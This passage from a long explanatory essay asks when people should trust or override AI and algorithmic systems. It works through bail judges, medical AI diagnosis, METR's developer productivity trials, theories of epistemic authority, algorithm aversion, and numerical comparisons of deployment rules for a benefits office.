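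The limits are tighter when the system rarely fails. MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right, so a doctor could be right where the system was wrong in at most 17% of them, provided that both scores describe the same mix of cases. Those could still be nearly half of the 36% that the doctors got right. For diagnosis, researchers can replace these limits with an exact count, because a doctor and a system can both diagnose the same written case. They can't do that for treatment, because they only see how a patient does under the treatment actually given.

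### Narrowing the range

Kallus shows that facts about the patients can narrow the range. The method calculates the limits separately for each kind of patient and then averages them. If X stands for the measured characteristics, and d(X) and s(X) are the success rates among patients who share them:

*E[max(0, d(X) − s(X))] ≤ h ≤ E[min(d(X), 1 − s(X))]*

Suppose half the patients in the trial have a flare-up of a condition their doctor has treated for years, and the other half have a new and puzzling complaint.

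| Patients | Do well with the doctor | Do well with the system | Possible share harmed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing condition | 95% | 80% | 15% to 20% |
| New complaint | 25% | 60% | 0% to 25% |
| All | 60% | 70% | 7.5% to 22.5% |

The overall averages are still 60% and 70%, but the share of patients harmed by the system must now be between 7.5% and 22.5%. More usefully, a patient with a long-standing condition now knows she should see her doctor. If everyone chose according to this table, 77.5% would do well.

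Many characteristics would not narrow the range. Dividing patients by eye colour, for example, would presumably give two groups with the same success rates and therefore the same limits. The lower limit rises above zero only if some group does better with the doctor. The upper limit falls only if the doctor's success rate sets the limit in some groups and the system's failure rate sets it in others, as in the table.

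With enough relevant facts, the two limits would move closer together, but the success rates would be less certain, as with any narrower reference class. The calculation also requires a fair comparison within each group. If people chose for themselves and those with milder symptoms preferred the chatbot, the chatbot's patients would do better even if its advice were no better than the doctor's. Random assignment prevents this. Without it, the researchers would have to measure the severity of the symptoms and anything else that affected both the choice and the outcome.

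### Patients who think they are different

Many patients would resist the system even if it had a better record. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied the reasons in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In one experiment, they offered university students a free stress assessment, telling some that a doctor would do it and others that a computer would. They told both groups that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% of the students offered the doctor signed up, compared with about 27% of those offered the computer.

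In other experiments, people chose between two providers with different accuracy records for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer. They gave less weight to a provider's better record when that provider was a machine.

Longoni and colleagues trace this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when people were choosing for someone else, or when the AI only advised and a doctor made the decision.

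The last of these may not reassure people in practice. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one American in four is comfortable with their doctor using AI. But people can be uncomfortable with something without refusing it, and the survey, unlike the stress experiment, did not ask people to choose between real providers.

The experiments suggest that feeling different from other patients is often a poor guide to how accurate a machine will be for you. A machine that overlooked important details about patients would do so for other people too, yet participants objected to it only for themselves. They also stopped objecting when the care was called personalised, although that label doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate.

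The limits on h show how many patients could be right to think they would do well only with the doctor. In the first example, at most 30 patients in 100 could be right, so if all 100 believed this, at least 70 would be wrong.

Bradford Hill pointed out that unusual patients are a problem for doctors too. A patient's doctor may never have seen her very rare disease, while the chatbot's training data may have included hundreds of papers about it. Being unusual may therefore be a reason for her to ask the chatbot.

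A patient has reason to choose the doctor when she can point to something different about her case that makes the chatbot less likely than the doctor to be right. Some differences stop mattering once she tells the chatbot about them. For example, if she takes a drug that changes the meaning of a blood test, a good chatbot will take that into account. Other differences are hard to put into words, such as how her abdomen feels when someone presses it, or how ill she looks compared with last month. A doctor who has known her for years can notice these things, which a chatbot would miss if it received only her typed messages.

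Suppose a woman who has had migraines for 20 years wakes with a headache that feels different from all of them. If she describes it to a chatbot as another migraine, the chatbot may give sensible advice about migraines. The change is specific and medically important, so it is a much better reason to see a doctor quickly than a general sense that her headaches are not like other people's. If the chatbot asks whether this headache is different and tells her to get urgent care, she should follow its advice.

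## How a person can judge whether they are an exception

The woman whose headache felt different from her migraines could name a fact that set her case apart, but many people who distrust a system have only a general belief that they judge better than it does. Some of them are right, but the belief is useful evidence only if people who do judge better hold it more often than people who don't.

In the mid-Atlantic city, an estimated one bail judge in ten did better than the risk score. Suppose a judge there knows this figure and believes she is one of the better judges. Suppose also that 80% of the better judges believe this about themselves, as do 50% of the others. Of every 100 judges, 8 of the 10 better ones and 45 of the other 90 would hold the belief. Of those 53 judges, 8 would be right, so her chance of being right is about 15%.

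Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

*Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the share of better judges who show the evidence divided by the share of other judges who do. Here it is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 1.6:9. If every judge in the city believed she beat the score, the ratio would be 1 and her chance of being right would stay at 10%, however sure she felt.

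How likely she must be to be an exception depends on what she could gain or lose. Suppose that using her own judgment would lower the misconduct rate among the people she releases by 1.5 points if she is one of the better judges, and raise it by 3.5 points if she isn't. The stronger and weaker groups of judges in the bail study differed from the score by about these amounts. If she has a 15% chance of being one of the better judges, she should expect her own judgment to raise the rate by about 2.7 points. She would break even at a 70% chance. To get from 10% to 70%, she needs evidence that is 21 times as common among the better judges as among the others.

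### Evidence that would move her further

A record of results can be evidence that strong. Suppose using the score at her release rate would lead to a misconduct rate of 12%, while the better judges average 10.5% and the others 15.5%. She has released 300 people, and 31 of them committed misconduct. A better judge is about 30 times as likely as one of the others to have that record, so her chance of being better rises from 10% to about 77%. A few hundred cases are informative here because misconduct is fairly common, whereas crashes are so rare that the clean driving record in the robotaxi example was much weaker evidence.

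Real judges, however, vary by degree rather than falling into two types, and many perform about as well as the score, so luck can put them ahead of it. In the bail study, 24% of judges beat the score in the raw figures, but only 10% were really better. Even if that 24% included every judge who was really better, a judge who knew only that she had beaten the score would have a 10 in 24 chance, or 42%, of being one of them. She also needs to know how large her lead was and how many cases it came from.

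If her confidence is evidence independent of her record, the ratio of 1.6 raises 42% to 53%, which is still short of 70%. But if she is confident because she has seen her record, combining them counts the same evidence twice, like a radiologist who treats an AI's finding based on the same shadow as a second opinion.

A judge can get some evidence without waiting for outcomes by checking her past decisions for the habits of the weaker judges in the study. Those judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and they seemed to become stricter after hearing about a violent crime committed by someone else on bail. Finding these habits would give her good reason to doubt that she is an exception, but not finding them would be much weaker evidence that she is one.

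### Which judges to compare herself with

The starting figure of 10% covers all the judges in the city. Suppose 20% of judges with long experience are better than the score, but only 2% of judges who used to be police officers are, and she belongs to both groups. With the same likelihood ratio of 1.6, her chance is 29% if she starts from the first group and 3% if she starts from the second. She could instead start from experienced judges who used to be police officers, but she may be the only one.

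Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, distinguish this problem, which concerns one individual, from what they call the reference class problem at scale, which concerns models that make predictions about many people. Let f(e) be the probability a model gives for case e, and let F(e) be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is consistent with a reference class S if its average prediction there is within a small margin, ε, of the actual rate:

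*|E[f(e) | e in S] − E[F(e) | e in S]| ≤ ε*

The problem at scale arises when two models are consistent with every class anyone has checked, but still disagree often:

*Pr[|f₁(e) − f₂(e)| > ε] ≥ ε*

With enough data, analysts can always resolve such a conflict by checking the cases where the models disagree as a new class. They collect the cases on which the models differ by more than ε and split them by which model's prediction is higher. At least one of these two sets contains a share of at least ε/2 of all cases. The models' average predictions in that set differ by more than ε, so the actual rate cannot be within ε/2 of both.

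Suppose two models predict which judges across a country will beat their local risk score. For one set of 500 judges, the first model's predictions average 30% and the second's average 10%, while 12% of the judges actually beat the score. Lowering the first model's predictions for these judges by 18 points reduces its average squared error on them by 0.18², or about 0.03. Analysts then look for the next disagreement and correct it the same way. Every correction reduces a model's error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and by then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Leaving out constant factors, reasonably accurate models would need about 34,000 cases to agree within five points on 95% of people.

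This helps whoever writes a rule for thousands of judges more than it helps one judge. Both corrected models may give her a 12% chance, but that is the rate for a group that includes her. If she is the only one in the group who trained as a psychiatrist, data about the others can't show what difference her training makes.

She can still make a sensible decision without a unique probability. The classes above put her chance at 3%, 15% or 29%, all far below the 70% she needs, so she should follow the score whichever class she uses. The choice of class becomes a serious problem only when reasonable classes give probabilities on both sides of the threshold. She would then do better to collect more evidence than to pick the class that gives her the highest chance.

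### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Philosophers who study authority have also asked what a person should do with their own reasons once someone more reliable has given a verdict. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, writing mainly about governments, held that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to work out for themselves what those reasons require.

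On Raz's account, whether something has authority depends on the person. His example is a government that has authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but perhaps not over an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, a risk score could have authority over nine judges in ten but not over the tenth. A judge who doesn't know whether she is an exception has to go by her evidence, and if that evidence gives her a 15% chance of being one, that is a poor reason to reject the score's authority.

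Raz also held that a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than being weighed against them. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if each then weighs the decision against their own view. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her preemption view, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for and against that belief. Under the total-evidence view, which Lange defends for AI, the person instead adds the authority's verdict to those reasons.

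Suppose a score puts a defendant's risk of misconduct at 20%, and the judge learns a fact that is twice as common among people who commit misconduct as among those who don't. On the total-evidence view, she should double the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the risk to 33%. That estimate is right if the fact is new and she has judged its strength correctly, but if the score already includes the fact, she would be right to set it aside and keep the estimate at 20%.

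Someone who used every fact perfectly would do best with total evidence. But the purchasing managers and most of the bail judges did worse than the systems whose output they saw, which favours preemption. The better policy for a particular person therefore depends on how well they can tell new facts from ones the system has already counted.

Critics of preemption worry that someone who has set aside all their own reasons could not recognise an absurd verdict. Raz partly answered this by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. Another total could be wrong by thousands and go unnoticed until someone repeats the sum. People can reject a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning, much as they can overrule a statistical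 table's prediction that a man will go to the cinema if they know he has broken his leg.

Private information narrows the dispute further. For Raz, a directive replaces only the reasons the authority was supposed to consider. A risk score based on criminal records was not designed to account for a threat against a witness, so even a defender of preemption could let the judge act on the threat. The two views differ mainly over weaker reasons that overlap with information the system already uses, such as a feeling that a defendant with a long record looks unreliable. People are probably worst at weighing these reasons, which favours preemption in such cases.

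### Trusting an expert without copying it

Treating opinions as probabilities makes it possible to state these conditions more exactly. Let π be a person's probabilities and P the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Let ρ be one particular set of probabilities the expert might have. The standard principle of deference to an expert, called Reflection, is:

*π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q), for every claim q*

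Dorst and colleagues show that the rule "a person who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt them" fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose an adviser is only 70% sure that she is the best adviser available. Someone who learns that she is the best will be certain of it, and so can't also adopt her 70%.

Their alternative is total trust. Let E(X) be the expert's estimate of some quantity X, and Eπ(X) the person's own. Total trust requires:

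*Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t*

If the person learns only that the expert's estimate is at least t, their own estimate should be at least t. It follows that the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Dorst and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to giving the expert the power of attorney described earlier.

When trust is limited to a single question, such as whether a patient has a disease, total trust is weaker than Reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt. In a medical version of an example from Dorst and colleagues, a system has assessed 100 patients.

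| System's probability of disease | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 50 | 25 |
| 0% | 25 | 0 |

A doctor who knows this record should not adopt the system's 60% as her own probability, because only half of the patients given that probability are ill. Reflection therefore fails, but she can still totally trust the system about the disease. Of the 75 patients given a probability of at least 60%, 50 (67%) are ill, and of the 75 given at most 60%, 25 (33%) are ill.

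Suppose treating an ill patient does 45 units of good and treating a healthy one does 55 units of harm, so that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 55%. A doctor who knows only that half the patients are ill will treat nobody. If she lets the system decide, it will treat 75 patients, for a net benefit of 875 units. If she corrects the system's 60% estimates to 50%, she will treat only the 25 patients who are certain to be ill, for a net benefit of 1,125 units. She is right to prefer the system's decisions to her own unaided ones, but she can do better still by correcting its known errors.

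Suppose the doctor notices a symptom that the system was not given, and that the symptom is equally informative whatever the system's answer. Reflection requires her to ignore it, because once she knows the system's probability, nothing else she knows may change her own. Total trust is less strict, and still holds among patients with the symptom as long as the symptom is between 0.75 and 3 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones.

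If the symptom is only half as common in ill patients, total trust fails. Among patients who have it, only 50% of those the system would treat are ill. Treating none of them is better than treating them all, though it would be best to treat only the ones the system is certain about. But if treatment were worthwhile above a probability of 40%, she should still prefer the system's decisions to her unaided ones, even though total trust fails.

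### Developers who misjudged what helped them

All these conditions assume that people have a reasonable idea of how a system compares with them. The evaluation organisation METR tested something close to this assumption in the trial of software developers mentioned earlier (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task.

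The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected them to take 24% less time. After the study, the developers still thought AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They could not tell how much difference the AI made. That is harder to notice, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

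The developers were free not to use AI even when it was allowed, so anyone who knew when it slowed them down could have avoided most of the loss. Becker and colleagues found a greater slowdown on tasks the developers knew well. This fits the idea that experts have less to gain from AI, though Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these comparisons.

Many bail judges seem to have given their own judgment too much weight, while the developers overrated the AI. Resolving to be humbler in general would have helped those judges but not the developers.

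METR (2026) reports the results of its second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the figure was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The belief that AI saves time may therefore have become true without developers getting any better at measuring its effect.

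People now report much larger gains from AI than before. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question, perhaps because AI speeds up many tasks that were hardly worth doing before. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

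METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial, and if so, learning how people usually go wrong can help a person judge their own case. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

A developer could run the same experiment on herself by tossing a coin before each task, but matching the first trial's precision would take about 250 tasks averaging two hours each, or 12 weeks of full-time work. Even with 246 tasks, the trial's confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%. One developer's share, about 15 tasks, would give an interval roughly four times as wide, too wide to tell a large gain from a large loss.

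By then she might be using a different model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models to speed up a piece of software. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped, but it suggests that a careful self-test could soon be out of date.

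### Why people prefer their own forecasts

People sometimes choose their own judgment even when they accept that a system is better on average. Experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, suggest a reason. People seem to care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two, but much less about the difference between one that is off by ten and one that is off by twelve. Participants paid more for a forecasting model with a higher chance of being perfect, even when its average performance was no better.

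Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 otherwise. The person's average error is 5, so the algorithm is better on average. But if an error feels as bad as its square root, the algorithm's errors feel like 2 and the person's feel like about 1.6 on average, so someone who feels this way will choose the person.

In other experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often when the outcome was less predictable, even if they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. That is a poor reason to prefer them when nobody can predict the outcome exactly, because the uncertainty limits the person as much as the algorithm.

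Preferring occasional perfection is reasonable if only perfection counts, as in a competition where the closest guess wins everything. It makes less sense for a manager forecasting demand, because a very bad forecast can leave a warehouse full of unsold goods. Before overriding a system, a person should therefore ask whether large errors would do much more harm than moderate ones, because if they would, the chance of an excellent forecast is not worth the risk.

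### Mistakes that overriding hides

People who override a machine too often may not learn from experience that they do. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by the management researchers de Véricourt and Gurkan, analyses a case in which a machine recommends whether to carry out a biopsy and a doctor makes the final decision. She has no prejudice against machines, and she revises her opinion of this one whenever she sees whether it was right. But if she decides against a biopsy, she may never find out whether it was.

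Suppose a doctor and a machine agree about 80 of 100 patients. Those cases can't show which of them is better, because both are right or both are wrong. For ten other patients, the doctor orders a biopsy against the machine's advice and finds three cancers. For the last ten, the machine recommends a biopsy and she decides against it. Five of those patients have cancer, but without a biopsy nobody knows. The doctor will remember three cancers that the machine would have missed and none that she missed herself. Following the machine in all 20 disagreements would have found two more cancers with the same number of biopsies.

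*Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), an account of the research from the authors' business school, explains that overriding can reinforce itself in this way. When the doctor decides not to test a patient, she doesn't learn that the machine was right, so her trust in it doesn't grow and she continues to override it. The research uses a mathematical model. Real doctors often get some of the missing information later, when an untreated cancer causes symptoms, but by then the doctor may not connect the cancer with her decision, or the patient may have gone elsewhere.

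A doctor can reduce the problem by writing down her own answer before she sees the machine's, and by following up the patients she decided not to test. Her record will then include disagreements that count against her as well as those in her favour. She can use it to estimate how often she is right in disagreements of the same kind, but not to identify the next patient about whom she is right and the machine is wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that measures of past performance require the correct answers, which nobody has when the decision is made.

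The bail judge faces the same difficulty with the people she detains. If many of the people she releases despite high risk scores commit misconduct, she has good reason to override the score less often. If few do, she has some evidence that she can recognise safe defendants with high scores, but none that she can recognise dangerous defendants with low scores.

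## Deployment rules for groups that humans serve better

A single doctor or judge may never see enough cases to learn where she does better than a system. A hospital, court or government office can pool the records of everyone who works there and decide in advance who handles which cases. It can let the system decide every case, let every worker override the system, route cases by type, give discretion only to workers with good records, keep the system out of certain situations, or let the person affected choose a human.

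Suppose an office decides 10,000 disability claims a year, of which 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 are unusual, for example because the claimant has several illnesses. A system errs on 4% of the ordinary claims and 25% of the unusual ones. The office's 100 caseworkers, who handle a representative 100 claims each, err on 10% and 15%. The table shows how many errors each rule would produce in a year, under assumptions explained below.

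| Rule | Errors on ordinary claims | Errors on unusual claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 900 | 150 | 1,050 |
| System decides everything | 360 | 250 | 610 |
| Every caseworker may override | 700 | 210 | 910 |
| Routing with perfect sorting | 360 | 150 | 510 |
| Routing with sorting errors | 414 | 170 | 584 |
| Discretion for good records | 382 | 232 | 614 |
| System excluded from one situation | 360 | 175 | 535 |
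| Claimants may opt out | 468 | 210 | 678 |

### Automating everything or letting everyone override

Full automation needs the least measurement, because the office only has to compare the overall error rates of the system and the caseworkers on its own mix of claims. People with ordinary claims face far fewer errors, but people with unusual claims suffer 100 more a year. The office may never notice this increase, because the overall error rate falls from 10.5% to 6.1%.

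Automation can also concentrate errors on the same people. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a popular hiring algorithm that underrates one applicant, who then loses out at every company that uses it.

If every caseworker may override the system, the office has to check the claims on which they disagree and count how often each was right. In the table, caseworkers override the system on 540 ordinary claims and 200 unusual ones. The system was wrong on 100 of the ordinary claims and 120 of the unusual ones, so the caseworkers correct 220 errors and make 520 new ones. People with unusual claims gain a little from this rule, and people with ordinary claims lose much more.

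These figures are invented, but most of the bail judges did worse than the risk score in much the same way. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16.

Some of the reasons people reject algorithms have little to do with the case. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list a desire for control, a belief that certain experts have unique knowledge, and a tendency to react more strongly to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. They say that rejecting a more accurate algorithm appears to be a mistake, but accept that there may be a good reason to prefer a human in a particular case. Letting workers override the system freely works well only if they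 usually have such a reason when they do so. It can also fail if workers stop checking the system's recommendations and approve them all.

### Sorting cases and sorting people

Routing requires error rates for the system and the caseworkers on each type of claim, and a way to recognise the type before anyone decides the claim. Let s be the share of unusual claims that the office correctly sends to caseworkers, and f the share of ordinary claims it sends them by mistake. If the claims it misplaces are typical of their type, routing beats full automation when:

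*s / f > (share of ordinary claims × system's lead on them) / (share of unusual claims × caseworkers' lead on them)*

Here the right side is (0.9 × 6) / (0.1 × 10), or 5.4. The table assumes that s is 80% and f is 10%, a ratio of 8, so routing prevents 80 errors and adds 54. If f were 20%, the ratio would be 4 and total errors would rise to 638, more than if the system handled every claim. People with ordinary claims whom the office mistakenly sends to a caseworker are worse off, since their risk of an error rises from 4% to 10%. Routing can also go wrong later if the mix of claims changes or caseworkers tire when they see only difficult claims.

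The office can give discretion to its best caseworkers only if it knows each person's error rate. Suppose ten of the 100 err on 3.7% of their claims (3% of ordinary ones and 10% of unusual ones), while the other 90 average 11.3%. If the office could identify the ten with certainty and let them decide their own claims without the system, there would be 586 errors in total.

In practice the office has to rely on something like last year's record. Suppose it gives discretion to anyone who made at most six errors in 100 claims, about the system's own rate. Nine of the ten would typically qualify, but so would about five of the other 90, by luck. The nine would prevent about 22 errors and the five would add about 26, so the total would be 614 errors, slightly worse than full automation. With a limit of four errors, about seven of the ten and one of the others would qualify, and the total would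 fall to about 598.

A strict limit is therefore better here, even though it excludes some caseworkers who deserve discretion. But under this rule, two people with identical claims may get different decisions depending on which caseworker handles them. The rule also gives caseworkers a reason to avoid difficult claims that could hurt their records.

### Exclusions and opt-outs

An office can avoid most sorting errors by not using the system in a situation that anyone can recognise. Suppose 300 of the unusual claims come from people who have worked in more than one country, which the claim form shows. The system errs on 40% of these claims, compared with 15% for caseworkers. Sending them all to caseworkers prevents 75 errors, three-quarters of the number that perfect routing would prevent.

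California's ban on driverless Waymos on freeways is an exclusion of this kind. To justify an exclusion by results, the office needs to know how both the system and people perform in that situation, but often it knows only that the system has failed there. If people do no better, the exclusion hurts those it was meant to protect, who may also wait longer for a decision. Exclusions tend to follow failures, so they don't cover new situations that the system handles badly. They can also stay in place after an update has fixed the problem if nobody retests the system.

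If claimants can opt out, the office has to measure who does. The condition for routing still applies, because the claimants are doing the sorting. In the table, an assumed 40% of people with unusual claims and 20% of people with ordinary claims opt out. That ratio of 2 is far below the 5.4 needed, so opting out raises the total from 610 to 678. The experiments on medical AI suggest that real ratios may also be low, since people who feel unusual are often wrong to think that a machine will fail them in particular.

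An opt-out has advantages that error counts don't measure. A claimant may want to explain her circumstances to a person, and may accept a higher risk of error in return. That is a good reason to offer the choice when she alone bears the consequences, but a weaker one in a criminal court, where a mistaken release can harm someone else. A claimant who knows her claim is weak may also choose whichever decider is more likely to make a mistake in her favour.

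### Advice built around what people know

An office that keeps caseworkers in charge can also change the advice they receive. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this by asking 1,083 people online to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions each. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best possible use of either the role or the type alone would be right 76% of the time.

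The standard algorithm recommended whichever decision was right for most applicants of each type. Most type E applicants were good, so it recommended hiring them. But many of the good ones were engineers, whom participants could recognise without help, and most type E applicants who weren't engineers were bad. A "complementary" algorithm therefore left engineers out of its calculations and recommended rejecting type E. Two further versions gave no advice about types B and C.

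| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Standard | 76.2% |
| Standard, with no advice on two types | 78.8% |
| Complementary, with no advice on two types | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

The complementary algorithm led to the best decisions, although it was less accurate on its own. Going by the published rates, someone who always followed it would have judged 72% of applicants correctly, compared with 76% for someone who always followed the standard algorithm. Participants made up for this by ignoring the complementary algorithm for many of the engineers.

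The experiment made this unusually easy, because participants had a chart showing exactly how role and type related to quality, and the researchers knew which applicants people could judge without help. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received advice misunderstood something about their algorithm, and the results in that group were mostly too noisy to show a benefit.

For more realistic settings, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from the mistakes people make without advice. If hiring a bad applicant is as bad as rejecting a good one, the algorithm should recommend hiring a type of applicant when most of the ones people reject are good. It should recommend rejecting a type when most of the ones people hire are bad, and otherwise give no advice. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result under certain assumptions, mainly that advice is at least as likely to change people's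 minds when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right.

But this method would not have found the best advice in their own experiment. Of the type E applicants whom unaided participants rejected, 53% were good, so the method would recommend hiring type E, as the standard algorithm did. An employer can do better by randomly assigning different kinds of advice and seeing which leads to the best decisions for each type of case. That takes longer and works only if people respond to a piece of advice the same way whichever algorithm it comes from.

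### When advice stops people from looking further

Workers may also gather less information of their own once they have a system's advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models this mathematically. In its main example, a doctor reads an AI's advice, decides how much further testing is worth the effort, and then chooses whether to treat. The AI identifies severely ill patients perfectly but cannot distinguish mildly ill patients from those the treatment would harm. The last two columns follow from the model's equations.

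| Patients | Share of all patients | Effect of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Mildly ill | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without the AI, the doctor runs tests and finds many of the mildly ill patients. With the AI, she knows when a patient isn't severely ill. Treating such a patient is much more likely to do harm than good, and further tests no longer seem worth the effort, so she stops testing and treats none of the mildly ill. The average benefit per patient falls from 0.364 to 0.300, about 17.6%.

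The doctor in this model reasons correctly. She is better off with the AI once the effort of testing is taken into account, but mildly ill patients are worse off, while the other two groups gain. A hospital that checked only whether the AI's advice was correct would find nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice cannot lower the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible conditions, such as ill and healthy. With three or more conditions, advice can lower it, and improving the advice may make decisions worse before it makes them better. These results are theoretical, and nobody knows how common the problem is in practice. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations track follow-up tests, searches and record reviews as well as final decisions. In the benefits office, a sudden drop in calls to claimants' doctors would be a warning sign.

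### Better at the part it handles

People whose only job is to check a system's answers may also miss its rare failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people can't watch for such failures for more than about half an hour. Later research on aviation, shipping and driving found that experts grow complacent about reliable machines just as novices do, and that training does little to prevent it. Users stay alert when a machine fails often, so the greatest danger comes from a machine that is right nearly all the time but still needs someone to catch its mistakes.

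Some researchers therefore argue that in high-stakes work, an organisation should hand over part of a decision only if the system is clearly better than a skilled person at that part. Being better on the task as a whole is not enough, because the people supervising the system will miss many of its errors on the parts it does badly. On this view, the benefits office should let the system decide ordinary claims alone and have caseworkers decide unusual claims without seeing the system's answer.

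New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after injuries, planned a system like this in 2018. Software would approve simple claims but could not refuse any, and staff would handle the rest. A mistaken approval could cost the corporation money, but nobody would lose cover because of the software alone.

The argument about supervision is convincing, but it doesn't show that the system's lead must be large. If checking the system's answers achieves nothing, the choice is between the system alone and a person alone, and even a small lead prevents some errors. Requiring a large lead makes most sense when the evidence is limited or when the system's errors are worse than a person's.

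### Whether a group may be made worse off

People who judge rules by their total results would choose from the last column of the first table. If perfect sorting is impossible, they would pick the exclusion, with 535 errors instead of the 1,050 that caseworkers make by themselves. But it leaves people with unusual claims facing 175 errors instead of 150. Others hold that a new system should leave no identifiable group worse off:

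*Group's error rate under the new rule ≤ its error rate before, for every group*

Only perfect routing meets this condition in the table. The office could also meet it by sending far more claims to caseworkers. Suppose it has to send caseworkers half of the ordinary claims to catch every unusual one. The total is then 780 errors, 630 on ordinary claims and 150 on unusual ones. Compared with the exclusion, this results in 25 fewer errors on unusual claims and 270 more on ordinary ones. It would reduce total harm only if an error on an unusual claim were more than 10.8 times as harmful as one on an ordinary claim.

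A defender of the best total can argue that someone who doesn't yet know what kind of claim they will make should prefer 535 errors to 780, but this argument doesn't cover the many people who do know. Someone with several chronic illnesses may file an unusual claim every time, and doesn't benefit when the system makes fewer errors on other people's claims. The condition has a weakness too, because it takes past performance as the standard. If caseworkers had always treated a group badly, a system that treated it equally badly would pass.

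*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) applies a similar condition to models that use facts such as a person's sex or age group. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a model that ignores these facts, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to belong to another group. Otherwise people have a reason to withhold the information or lie about it.

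In one example, a model screens 1,152 people for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding sex and age group to the model's inputs reduced its overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. This can happen when a simple model adds one adjustment for sex to another for age. Such a model will overestimate the risk for young women, for example, if being young and being female each raise the risk in general but the two together do not.

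In this example, the clinic knows everyone's sex and age, so it can use the original model for the two groups that do worse with the new one. This would reduce the overall error rate slightly further, to about 19%. The two views conflict only when the organisation can't identify the groups that do worse in advance, or when treating them separately costs too much.

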